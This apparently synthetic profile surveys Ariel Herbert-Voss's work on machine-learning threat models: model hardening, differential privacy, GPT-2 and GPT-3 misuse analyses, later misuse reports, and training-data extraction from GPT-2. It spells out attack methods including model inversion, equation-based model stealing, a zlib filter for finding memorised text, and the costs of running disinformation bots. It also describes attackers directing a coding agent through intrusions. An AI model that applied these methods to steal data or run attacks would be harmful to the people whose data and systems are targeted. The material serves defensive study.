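# Ariel Herbert-Voss on practical threat models for machine learning security

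## From protecting the model to attacking the whole system, 2018–2019

Ariel Herbert-Voss, called Ari in recent press coverage, is a security researcher who studies how people attack machine learning systems and how they might use such systems to attack others. Goldman (2026), in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*, reports that he grew up in a mostly Mormon community in Utah, was part of the online hacker scene until friends "started getting arrested", and left a Harvard doctorate in machine learning unfinished. He also co-founded the AI Village, an AI security gathering at the hacker conference DEF CON. He joined OpenAI in 2019 as its first security research hire. In 2023 he and Vlad Ionescu, who had led offensive security teams at Meta, founded RunSybil, a company whose AI agents test live software by trying to break into it.

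Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. By 2018 adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks and of defences against them, had produced a large catalogue of ways to make a model fail. Herbert-Voss has repeatedly argued that defenders should start from what real attackers do, what it costs them and how an organisation has deployed its model, rather than from this catalogue. He had not yet adopted this approach in May 2018, when he gave a talk that took its attacks straight from the research papers.

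### Threat models and attacks

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what they can do. The appropriate defence depends on these details. Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, a think-tank study that credits Herbert-Voss as one of 24 contributors, compares several attackers. A criminal might hold the computers that run a model to ransom. A rival company would rather copy the model's design and, if possible, its training data. A military unit might only want to change what a weapon's sensors detect, so that the weapon overlooks the unit.

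Access matters as much as motive. Someone with black-box access can query a model without seeing its code or its weights, the numbers it has learned; someone with white-box access can see both. Customers who reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts inputs from outsiders and returns the model's outputs, normally have black-box access. Five attacks recur in what follows:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A little noise added to a photograph of a panda can make an image classifier report a gibbon.
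- Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. In Herpig's illustration, an attacker deletes every blue-eyed person from a collection of criminals' photographs, and the resulting facial recognition system lets blue-eyed criminals pass.
- Model theft means copying a model's behaviour by querying it and fitting a substitute. A competitor could send 100,000 pictures to a commercial classifier and train its own network on the answers. (Stealing the weight files themselves is weight theft.)
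- Model inversion means working back from a model's outputs to information about its training data. An attacker who knows only a person's name might recover a likeness of the face from a facial recognition API.
- Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training records, which an attacker can then extract. If a company trains a language model on private emails, an outsider can search its predictions for anything in the format of a credit card number.

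### Hardening the model

Herbert-Voss (2018), in *Machine Learning Model Hardening For Fun and Profit*, told people who put models behind APIs that using a "vanilla" model, with no hardening, was a bad idea. He gave the talk on 12 May 2018 in Beijing, where AI Village had a programme at DEF CON China, and again that August at DEF CON 26. AI Village's transcript of the August version, which has the same title, contains much of the reasoning that the slides condense.

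Herbert-Voss described machine learning as a series of stages. Engineers collect raw data, extract features from it, train and test many candidate models, and put the best one online, where customers send queries and receive predictions. The attacker he had in mind has the same access as a customer. In August, he explained that this attacker wants either to force a wrong prediction or to steal data.

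A table in the slides marks whether each of four attacks targets the data, the model or the predictions. Adversarial examples and model theft have one mark each. Model inversion and memorisation have two, which fits how they work, since both use a model's outputs to recover the records it was trained on. The table omits data poisoning, which came up only in August, in an aside about organisations that train a model jointly. One dishonest participant can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can later exploit. The omission matters because a poisoner may never need to use the API that the rest of the talk focuses on defending.

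Herbert-Voss explained why encryption, which seems the obvious defense against data theft, is disappointing. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input private. He called fully homomorphic schemes "incredibly slow" and said multi-party computation needs less computing power but more communication between the parties.

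A more serious objection to homomorphic encryption than its slowness was that it doesn't stop attackers from inferring training data from a model's answers. If a model computes f(x) for a query x, a homomorphic scheme works only if decrypting the encrypted result also gives f(x). A customer who decrypts the answer can therefore infer as much about the training data as he could from an unencrypted model's answer. In Herbert-Voss's terms, the attacks rely on statistical relationships in the data, and this kind of encryption preserves them. Without those relationships, the model would learn nothing. Encryption does stop a different attacker, such as a cloud host or an intruder who would otherwise read the raw records off the machine. A company concerned about that kind of attacker might have good reason to accept the slowness.

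Herbert-Voss gave four practical tips. One was to give users the bare minimum of information, which makes model inversion harder. In this attack, the attacker submits a picture, reads the model's confidence that it shows a particular person, alters the picture, and keeps any change that raises the score. After enough rounds, the picture begins to resemble the face the model associates with that person. Without the confidence score, the attacker has very little to guide the changes. In August, Herbert-Voss suggested that companies that want to keep publishing scores round them, which he described as an easy and "really dirty" form of differential privacy.

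Adding noise to predictions, another of the tips, obscures the same signal. Limiting the number of queries makes the search slow and difficult. Herpig likewise writes that model inversion needs inside knowledge of the model, a large number of queries, or both. Stealing a model by building a substitute also takes many answers. The remaining tip was to send each query to several models and return an aggregate of their answers, which hides the quirks of any single model.

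Memorisation was harder to defend against. Herbert-Voss warned in August that if a network has memorised a card number, making its outputs less precise will not protect the number, because an attacker can run a search algorithm over the model's predictions until it finds a well-formed one. The protection has to be added during training.

### Differential privacy

The method he recommended for this, and called the most reliable form of hardening so far, was differential privacy. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes what a system outputs. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for one person's record, let M be a procedure with some randomness in it (a training algorithm, say, or a noisy statistic), and let S be any set of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every S,

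Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger privacy guarantee. For ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. If a result would have come up 20% of the time without a given patient's record, it comes up between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time with it. The lower limit follows because the inequality also holds with D and D′ exchanged. An attacker who sees the result therefore learns almost nothing about whether that patient was in the data. The bound holds however clever the attacker is, and Herbert-Voss stressed that it holds even when the attacker knows the training method and has the model's parameters.

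In practice, he explained, a defender adds noise and counts the requests. To publish a headcount at ε = 0.1, the standard method adds random noise averaging about 10 in either direction, which matters little in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 12 useless. The defender counts requests because leaks accumulate. On the simplest accounting the epsilons add up, so ten answers at 0.1 each give a total of 1 and a factor of about 2.7. Fifty give a total of 5 and a factor of about 148, at which point the guarantee means very little. Herbert-Voss called the permitted total a privacy budget. If it is too high, the data leaks, and if it is too low, the predictions are too noisy to use. He joked that once an operator has leaked too much, the best option is to burn the database down and start over.

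For neural networks he pointed to a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, in which a model improves through many small corrections. At each step, the private version takes a random subset of examples and computes a correction for each. It shrinks any correction larger than a fixed limit, averages the corrections, adds noise, and then adjusts the model. The limit caps how much one record can change the model, and the noise hides most of the remaining influence. The procedure keeps a running total of the privacy loss across all steps. Unlike adding noise to outputs, this method incurs all its privacy loss during training, so a busy API can answer any number of queries without adding to it.

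Accuracy suffers, but Herbert-Voss said in August that losing a few points on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, did not matter and that security people like something that works. A similar loss might matter to a hospital.

Herbert-Voss also narrowed his claim for differential privacy between the two versions of the talk. In May he drew it as a hardening step against all four attacks. In August he called it the most reliable method "against data exfiltration", and the definition supports only this narrower claim. The inequality limits the influence of one training record. A model thief wants what the model learned from the whole dataset, which a useful private model still reveals. An adversarial example changes the query, not the training data, so the guarantee does not cover it either.

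### Attacking the system

By August 2018, Herbert-Voss already wanted to move past the standard research agenda. He said he probably should have called his talk "beyond adversarial examples", described work on those as something of an arms race, and moved on because he thought there were "more important attacks". But his list of attacks still came from the literature, and he credited a paper for each one. The list was incomplete as a threat model because it specified the attacker's goal and type of access, but not the attacker's identity or budget, or whether there was an easier way in.

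In the slot before his in Beijing the same day, Raphael Norwitz demonstrated an easier attack, using malware that overwrites a neural network's weights in the memory of a Windows 7 machine. According to the abstract in the AI Village programme, an attacker can scramble the weights without crashing the program, or retrain the network to respond to chosen triggers. An attacker with this access doesn't need to query the API, and none of the four tips would hinder the attack.

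Herbert-Voss (2019) started from this kind of attacker in *Don't Red-Team AI Like a Chump*, a 45-minute talk at DEF CON 27 on 9 August 2019. Red teaming is testing a system by acting as its adversary, and the talk was about how this is done badly for AI. He wrote in the abstract that most of the popular attacks on AI target the algorithm rather than the system around it. He argued that such a threat model "doesn't hold up" in practice, and his main examples were self-driving cars and facial detection. He advised red teams to primarily target the data processing pipeline, which is the chain of collection, processing, training and serving through which data reaches a model and its outputs reach users.

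The abstract doesn't elaborate on the two examples, but work from the same months illustrates how much of a system can be attacked besides the model. Harang (2019), in *BSides/AI Village slide decks*, recommended Herbert-Voss's talk on "attacking entire systems" and conceded that his own, on hacking facial recognition, was arguably red-teaming like a chump. His slides divide facial recognition into two models: one finds a face in the picture, and the other turns it into a list of numbers to compare with the faces on file. The operator adds people to the file by enrolling their photographs. An impostor who gets his own photograph enrolled under an employee's name therefore beats the system even when both models work perfectly, and making the models robust to altered pixels would not prevent this.

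For cars, Herpig traces the steps from photographing stop signs to braking for one. A carmaker's supplier photographs signs, staff label the pictures, and engineers train a classifier on them. The car's camera then feeds images to the classifier, which triggers the brakes when it detects a stop sign, and the brakes' speed sensor reports back. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps, but the attacks differ greatly in difficulty and reach. Defacing a sign is easy and hard to prevent, since the carmaker doesn't control the street, but it affects only the cars that pass. Tampering with the supplier's images or the carmaker's computers takes more skill and could compromise every car that uses the model. A research paper on perturbed stop signs covers one of these steps. A real attacker's choice would depend on whether he wants to cause a single crash or compromise a whole fleet.

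A case in Herpig's study is a better example than either of these. In February 2019 a security researcher found an unsecured database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese company that supplied facial recognition to the police. It held identification numbers, addresses, photographs and tracked movements for around 2.5 million people. Anyone who found the database could have obtained the original photographs, whereas model inversion would have recovered only blurred likenesses, one person at a time and after many queries.

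In his 2018 hardening talk, Herbert-Voss began with attacks that researchers had shown to be possible and went through defenses that would weaken each one. In 2019 he began with the deployed system and looked for the part an attacker would choose. The change was smaller than the second talk's title suggests, because half of the 2018 advice was already system security. Trimming outputs and capping queries are controls on the API and don't require changing the model. His 2020 Black Hat talk and later academic studies take up the empirical question of how often real attackers target the pipeline.

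Others held similar views. A year earlier, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had argued from within the research community that the security case for studying tiny, restricted perturbations was much weaker than the case for other sets of rules. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), Schneier compared the field with cryptanalysis in the 1990s. He thought attackers would probably get into most machine learning systems through insecure software, even though mathematical attacks were good for publishing papers.

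### When an impractical attack becomes cheap

The algorithm is still worth studying, because a threat model based on how difficult attacks are can quickly become outdated. An attack that first takes expertise and months of work takes only an afternoon once somebody packages the method as a tool. Herbert-Voss was doing some of this packaging himself. In the abstract for the August 2018 talk, he promised red-team tools that would "easily check" black-box APIs for weakness to various mathematical exploits.

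Access also gets easier. Herpig observes that attackers can usually obtain a copy of a finished product and probe it for as long as they like, and cites the security firm Skylight, which in July 2019 published a way to bypass Cylance's machine-learning malware scanner by attacking its algorithm. Three weeks later, Herbert-Voss told DEF CON that such attacks were mostly the wrong thing to worry about. Skylight's attack shows that the algorithm is sometimes the weak point, but it doesn't refute Herbert-Voss, who was objecting to a habit of looking only at the algorithm.

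Defenders also need lead time. An operator can cap queries in a day, but private training requires building the model again, so a company that waits until extraction is easy will have a model that leaks data in service while it retrains. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* offers a separate justification for work on small perturbations, that it can be a contribution to core machine learning even without an attacker. That seems right, but it is a reason to fund the research and gives a security team no reason to put it first.

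In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. Herbert-Voss later told Goldman his reaction was that "this changes everything about the economics" of running a cyber campaign.

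## Who would misuse a language model, and at what cost: GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019–2020

A cyber campaign takes a lot of writing. Somebody has to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware, keep up fake profiles, and answer the victims who reply. GPT-2 could write passable text for almost nothing, which is presumably what Herbert-Voss meant about the economics. He told Goldman that he sent a couple of hacking demonstrations to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, then its head of policy. Both were worried about misuse and asked him to come and do security research. He gave this account in March 2026, when he was running a security company, and it is less guarded than the analyses he worked on in 2019 and 2020.

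### The GPT-2 release report

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) sets out the evidence behind these decisions. Herbert-Voss, listed under Harvard rather than OpenAI, is fifth of its 15 authors, who are ordered by contribution. The paper credits a few studies to particular authors but doesn't specify what Herbert-Voss contributed, so the misuse assessment shouldn't be attributed to him alone.

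They sorted attackers into three tiers. The lowest consists of people with little skill or money, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. People in the middle tier can program moderately well and would build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled and well-resourced groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state.

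Even the lowest tier can do damage if a product is badly designed. The standard example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter. Trolls sent it offensive phrases, and it began tweeting offensively. Microsoft took it down and apologised. The trolls needed no knowledge of machine learning, because Tay's replies drew on what users had said to it. Solaiman and colleagues describe the attack as effectively poisoning Tay's dataset and exploiting its API. The weakness was in the data pipeline, where Herbert-Voss was telling red teams to look that same year. GPT-2 was less exposed to this kind of attack, since OpenAI was releasing a finished model rather than a complete interface. Solaiman and colleagues thought malicious prompts were the greater risk.

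OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Most of these people understood little about machine learning, and few announced explicit plans. OpenAI later found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the lower tiers were a less immediate threat than they had thought.

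GPT-2 wrote well enough to be misused, but the researchers who showed this did work that a spammer would have to repeat. A Cornell team generated fake news stories with the larger versions of the model and chose the most readable three or four of every 20. When people rated the chosen stories, about 75% of the ratings were "credible", much the same as for real *New York Times* articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and got text consistent with each ideology, but it had to assemble the training data itself.

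Solaiman and colleagues saw that this difficulty might not last. Because getting convincing messages out of the model took close supervision, somebody had an incentive to build a public API that would produce them for everyone. They compared this to the DeepFakes app, which let ordinary users swap faces in videos, and LOIC, a program for flooding websites with traffic. Neither takes much skill to use. They called such an API a substantial threat but could not predict when it would arrive.

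### The GPT-3 threat analysis

In May 2020 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. The paper's list of contributions credits Herbert-Voss with the threat analysis of malicious use, and Clark with leading the wider analysis of ethical impacts and advising Herbert-Voss. It names others as the writers, so the wording of the threat analysis may not be Herbert-Voss's.

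The analysis uses a standard security method. An assessor identifies the threats, estimates the likelihood and impact of each, and combines the two to get the risk, in the simplest version by multiplying them. For example, an attack with a 1% chance of causing $10 million in damage carries the same expected loss, $100,000, as one with a 50% chance of causing $200,000. The paper gives no such figures, but uses the method to organise three questions: what people could do with a language model, who would do it, and what would make it worthwhile for them.

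Almost any harmful activity that depends on text could benefit from a language model. The paper's examples include misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays, abuse of legal and government processes, and pretexting, in which a fraudster invents a story to win someone's trust. Many of these need competent writers, and GPT-3 could produce several paragraphs that readers had trouble telling from human writing.

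On the second question, OpenAI kept the tiers and updated the evidence. It had seen fewer experiments on the forums since the burst of discussion in spring 2019, which had followed press coverage, and no successful deployments. It judged that misuse by the lower two tiers was not immediate, "but significant improvements in reliability could change this". For APTs, it consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no change in relevant operations since GPT-2. They thought language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and methods of controlling their output were still crude.

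The third question was about incentives. Attackers already have methods that work, and they choose among them partly by cost, scalability and ease of deployment. Phishing is popular at every tier because it is cheap, easy and yields many passwords. Sending another thousand emails costs almost nothing, so a campaign is profitable even if hardly anyone falls for it. A language model would lower the cost further. But attackers also want predictable tools, and GPT-3 chose each word partly at random. Some of its output would be nonsense even if a developer restricted it to the most likely words.

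### A bot that is right 99% of the time

The paper illustrates this with a disinformation bot that writes coherent posts 99% of the time. If it writes 10,000 posts, about 100 will be incoherent, but the operator doesn't know which, so somebody has to read them all. At ten seconds each, that takes about 28 hours, still far less than the 167 hours needed to write them by hand at a minute each. But ten times as many posts would take ten times as long to read, which is why the paper says that the human filter restricts how far the operation can scale. Generating the text is cheap by comparison, since the same paper puts the energy cost of 100 pages at a few cents.

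The example assumes that incoherent posts are worth catching. The operator should stop paying someone to read posts when reading one costs more than the expected loss from publishing it unread, which is the chance that it is incoherent times the loss if it is. To use invented prices, a reader who earns $6 an hour and spends ten seconds on each post costs about 1.7 cents a post. Suppose an incoherent post gets a fake account banned and a new account costs $2. If 99% of posts are coherent, the expected loss is 2 cents a post, so reading is barely worth the cost. At 99.9%, the expected loss falls to 0.2 cents, and the operator can dismiss the reader.

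The loss from an incoherent post matters as much as the error rate. If nobody looks closely at the posts and an incoherent one does no harm to the operation, the operator never needed a reader, and a much worse bot would do. If one bad post would expose a network that cost $5,000 to build, he should keep reading the posts until errors are rarer than about one in 300,000. Conversations also require a lower error rate than single posts. If a scam takes 50 messages and errors are independent, a bot that writes 99% of its messages coherently gets through only about 60% of conversations without an error, compared with about 95% for a bot at 99.9%.

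A script can also check the output in place of a person. By 2019 the Cornell researchers had written one that threw out GPT-2 texts with common faults. A script that caught 90 of the 100 bad posts would have roughly the same effect as raising the bot's reliability to 99.9%. Many operators can tolerate some errors, though the paper was right that an operator who wanted none would need a human to check everything.

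In September 2020, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* gave a less reassuring assessment. It concluded that without safeguards, successful weaponisation was likely and would take little experimentation. The paper considered what extremists could do, whereas OpenAI had looked at what people were doing, so the two assessments partly answer different questions. But they also disagree about how hard language models were to control. The main result of OpenAI's paper was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. An extremist might therefore no longer need to retrain a model, as the Middlebury team had done with GPT-2, so the barrier to misuse was probably lower than OpenAI's threat analysis suggested.

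### What forum monitoring misses

OpenAI based its judgement that misuse was not immediate largely on what people wrote in places it could read. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could miss states and sophisticated criminal groups. They also thought advanced persistent threats (APTs) were the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

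Finding no misuse is reassuring only if monitoring would probably have detected it. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of misuse at 20% for amateurs and 20% for APTs. If monitoring would detect 80% of amateur misuse, finding none lowers the estimate for amateurs to about 5%. If it would detect only 5% of misuse by APTs, finding none lowers the estimate for APTs to about 19%. Monitoring forums therefore supported a conclusion about the lower tiers but almost none about APTs. This mattered less for the decision to release GPT-2, because Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly the lower tiers.

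The professional analysts consulted for the GPT-3 paper were a better source on APTs, since they study what these groups do. But their evidence has a gap too. If a model replaces a hired writer, a phishing campaign gets cheaper, but the emails may look the same to an analyst who sees nothing else. The analysts had a stronger argument about motive, which was that a state that already employs plenty of writers had little reason to switch to an unreliable model.

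### Abuse after the API opened

The GPT-3 paper predicted that researchers would eventually develop models consistent and steerable enough to attract more interest from malicious actors. This forecast is hard to refute because it sets no date. The reasons behind it are more specific, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about them.

OpenAI itself built the easy public interface, and at first it vetted developers by hand from a waiting list. Before the API opened to everyone, Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) concluded that a model like GPT-3 might substantially reduce the work of writing disinformation. OpenAI later opened the API to all developers and credited its progress on safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. In March 2022, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*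 that API misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

Disinformation bots did arrive, and their main problem was finding an audience. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), a report by OpenAI, describes accounts linked to a Philippine marketing company that generated thousands of comments about politics, typically of ten words or fewer. None of the comments the investigators found got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most got none. Another operation, probably Chinese, generated 220 comments for a TikTok video smearing a Pakistani activist. The video displayed 199 comments, so most of the apparent public reaction came from the operation itself. The operators lost nothing if a ten-word comment was incoherent, and more reliable text would not have attracted more readers.

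Attackers with more at stake used models to do their existing work faster. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks in the 20 months to October 2025, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. One Chinese-language group used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages. It took care over tone and regional vocabulary but left implausible contact details in the signatures. It was also researching how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. This fits the 2020 account of incentives well, since the attackers kept a method that worked and reduced the work it required.

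The closest match to the 99% bot is a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Social media ads led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The next stage mixed human operators with automation through the API, and then a "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the victim to pay. The scammers thus automated first contact, where mistakes mattered less because the target was not yet paying, and kept people for the later stage. Their messages suggest that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

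The same report provides rare evidence about the top tier. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned of this only because the user edited the reports in ChatGPT. Account logs reveal far more than forums do, but they don't cover models that attackers run themselves. The size of the staff suggests that the models had not removed the need for labour.

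Later evidence is harder to fit into the three tiers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though better detection may account for some of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Solaiman and colleagues had expected better tools to narrow the gap between tiers, and it seems to have narrowed a good deal.

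The account with the highest score belonged to an espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The group used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but had set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out many stages of the attack by itself. An unreliable model is better suited to hacking than to propaganda because an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether a stolen password opens an account, and try again without needing a human to read its output.

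By late 2026, less skilled attackers could get this kind of automation ready-made. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. Attackers were taking agent software designed for red teaming, which Herbert-Voss's company automates for defenders, and running it on cheap open models or on API access bought from illegal resellers. OpenAI's original safeguard, manually vetting customers, doesn't cover open models and does little if a vetted customer resells access. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools.

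The NCSC found that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, the kind of change readers of the GPT-3 analysis would have expected. According to Martin, the tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. For now, defenders who respond when they detect these tools can raise the cost of failed attempts again.

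## Attacks on deployed systems and simple defences, 2020 and after

In August 2020, three months after the GPT-3 paper, Herbert-Voss turned back from the use of models in attacks to attacks on the models themselves. He gave a 40-minute talk, *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning* (Herbert-Voss, 2020), at Black Hat USA, a security industry conference held online that year. In the abstract, he complained that hype had reduced the subject to "gradient-based comparisons of blueberry muffins and chihuahuas". An attacker can use a gradient to work out how to change each pixel of a picture to push a model towards a wrong answer. He thought such examples gave security teams a poor idea of their risks, and that the usual advice on defence was also poorly matched to real threats.

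A month earlier, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had taken a similar view, arguing that most relevant attackers can't make tiny changes to a model's inputs, and that nothing restricts an attacker to tiny changes anyway. Herbert-Voss presented a year's research on real attacks against recommendation engines, trading platforms, email filters, face recognition and malware detection.

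### Bad inputs and model leakage

An attendee's summary of the talk, posted by the software security company Veracode, divides the attacks into two classes. One is bad inputs, where the attacker feeds a system data that leads it to the decision he wants. Twitter bots posted messages to influence systems that trade cryptocurrency, and click farms, which employ people to click, boosted product ratings. Neither attack requires knowledge of the model's internals. If a trading system buys a coin whenever tweets about it are enthusiastic, and a thousand bots praise the coin, the system loses money even though it is working as designed.

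The other class is model leakage, where the attacker learns enough about a system to plan an attack on it. In Veracode's example, a group published fake apps on an Android store, recorded how people used them, and trained a model to imitate that behaviour. The model then passed as real users in apps that earn money from use, without triggering fraud detection. This case fits the class awkwardly because the attackers copied the users and, as described, did not need to query the fraud detector. Hiding the detector's outputs might therefore not have stopped them.

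Herbert-Voss recommended three defences. Operators can keep lists of data sources, blocking known bad ones or admitting only known good ones. They can check one source against another. They can also avoid showing users raw statistics, for example by rounding a model's scores, which he had already suggested in 2018.

The company with the trading system switched to an allow list. This keeps out new bots, but a thief who takes over a listed account can post as a trusted source, and the system misses any news that an unlisted account breaks. Lists are less effective against click farms, whose workers are real people with accounts that may look ordinary. A second signal, such as proof of purchase, is more useful against them.

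The advice spread quickly, and in the same month Hamiel's (2020) slides, *Attacking and Defending AI*, gave security professionals much the same list and referred them to Herbert-Voss's talk. Hamiel also recommended starting with the basics and limiting retraining, which would have protected a chatbot like Tay. The slides advised caution with homomorphic encryption and with combining several models, a technique Herbert-Voss had recommended in 2018, because both can reduce performance and accuracy.

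### Two cameras and a rounded score

According to Veracode's summary of the talk, using two cameras cut false positives in face recognition by about 75%, rounding outputs reduced the ability to reverse-engineer one model by 60%, and following all three recommendations reduced attacks by about 85%. The summary gives no sample or method for any of these figures. The chapter list of the recording, Black Hat's *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning*, confirms that the talk covered trading bots, model leakage and the three defences, but contains no figures. The figures are best treated as anecdotes, although simple calculations suggest what the first two could mean.

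A false positive in face recognition means accepting the wrong person. Suppose a camera does this 4% of the time. If two cameras must agree and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.16% of the time (4% of 4%), a cut of 96%. A 75% cut leaves 1%, which means that when one camera is wrong, the other is wrong 25% of the time instead of 4%. This suggests correlated errors, as one would expect from two cameras that see the same face in the same light and perhaps run the same model. Veracode adds that the improvement grew as the cameras moved further apart, which fits this explanation.

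If each camera fails to recognise 5% of employees, and these errors are independent, requiring both cameras to agree turns away nearly 10%. The figure also seems to describe ordinary mistakes, and a second camera would not stop an impostor enrolled under an employee's name.

Rounding helps because exact scores can reveal a simple model's parameters. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a number z. It then reports the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone who sees p can recover z, the log-odds, since z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 0.731 gives z = 1.0. If the API rounds the score to 0.7, the true score is between 0.65 and 0.75, and z is between about 0.62 and 1.10.

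Each exact score gives the attacker one equation in the unknown weights. A model with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 queries usually suffice. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used such equations to copy a digit-recognition model they had trained on Amazon's service. The attack took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

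They then tried the attack with labels only, which reveal even less than rounded scores. For simple two-class models, they concentrated on inputs near the border between the classes and needed 827 queries on average to match the original on over 99% of inputs. That would cost about 8 cents at Amazon's price. For more complex models, the label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as the attacks on exact scores.

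A rounded score is generally no safer than a label alone, because the attacker can work out the label from the score. Rounding therefore only slows theft, and it matters most when the operator also caps queries. If Veracode's 60% means each answer yields 60% less information, a thief would need 2.5 times as many answers, and the 7-cent theft would cost about 18 cents.

The 85% figure is the hardest to interpret because it could refer to attempted or successful attacks, over a week or a year. A company that adopts an allow list may see bot attacks fall sharply the next day, even if the bots' owners adapt the next month.

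### Extracting training data from GPT-2

Herbert-Voss continued to work on research attacks. In December 2020, he and 11 co-authors showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2020) that people who could only query GPT-2 could recover text from its training data. The paper lists him among those who proposed the question, framed the threat model, and wrote code to generate candidate passages and check them.

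The attacker in this threat model has black-box access to a language model, including the probabilities it assigns to the next words. He generates a large amount of text and picks out passages that the model seems to have memorised. The team used GPT-2 to generate 600,000 passages in three equal batches. For the first, GPT-2 wrote without a prompt. For the second, the team made the first few words more random so that the passages varied more. For the third, GPT-2 continued snippets from web pages.

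To find memorised text, the team compared the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to passages with other measures, including how well zlib, an ordinary compression program, could compress them. A high probability alone does not show memorisation, because GPT-2 also assigns high probability to repetition, such as "I love you" over and over. Repetition also compresses well, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib can barely compress, such as one containing a stranger's phone number, was probably in the training data.

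The six tests and three batches made 18 combinations. The team took 100 passages from each, searched for them online, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. Of the 1,800 passages, 604 were memorised. The best combination, web snippets with zlib, found 67 memorised passages in its 100, whereas raw probability found 9 among the passages generated without a prompt. Sixteen of the 604 contained contact details for private individuals, and one passage gave a person's name, address, email, phone and fax number. Larger models memorised more. In a test with web addresses that were repeated within a single training document, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, and the smallest reproduced none.

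The attack assumed realistic access, since GPT-3 was already available through an API. The motive was less realistic, because GPT-2 had learned from public web pages and the team collected whatever training text it could find. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 partly because that text was public, to avoid doing harm. A model that a company has trained on its customers' emails would be a much better target. Herbert-Voss's part in the work suggests that he objected to attacks that assume unrealistic access, not to research attacks in general.

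His Black Hat advice would have given only partial protection. Hiding the probabilities makes memorised text harder to pick out but, as he had warned in 2018, doesn't protect it. At least 0.1% of the 600,000 passages contained memorised text. A list of sources would have helped more before training, since many of the personal details came from sites known to host sensitive material, such as Pastebin, the 12th most common domain in GPT-2's data. Differential privacy, his preferred remedy in 2018, is awkward here because it protects one record at a time, and a person's details may appear on several web pages.

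### What attackers do and what systems allow

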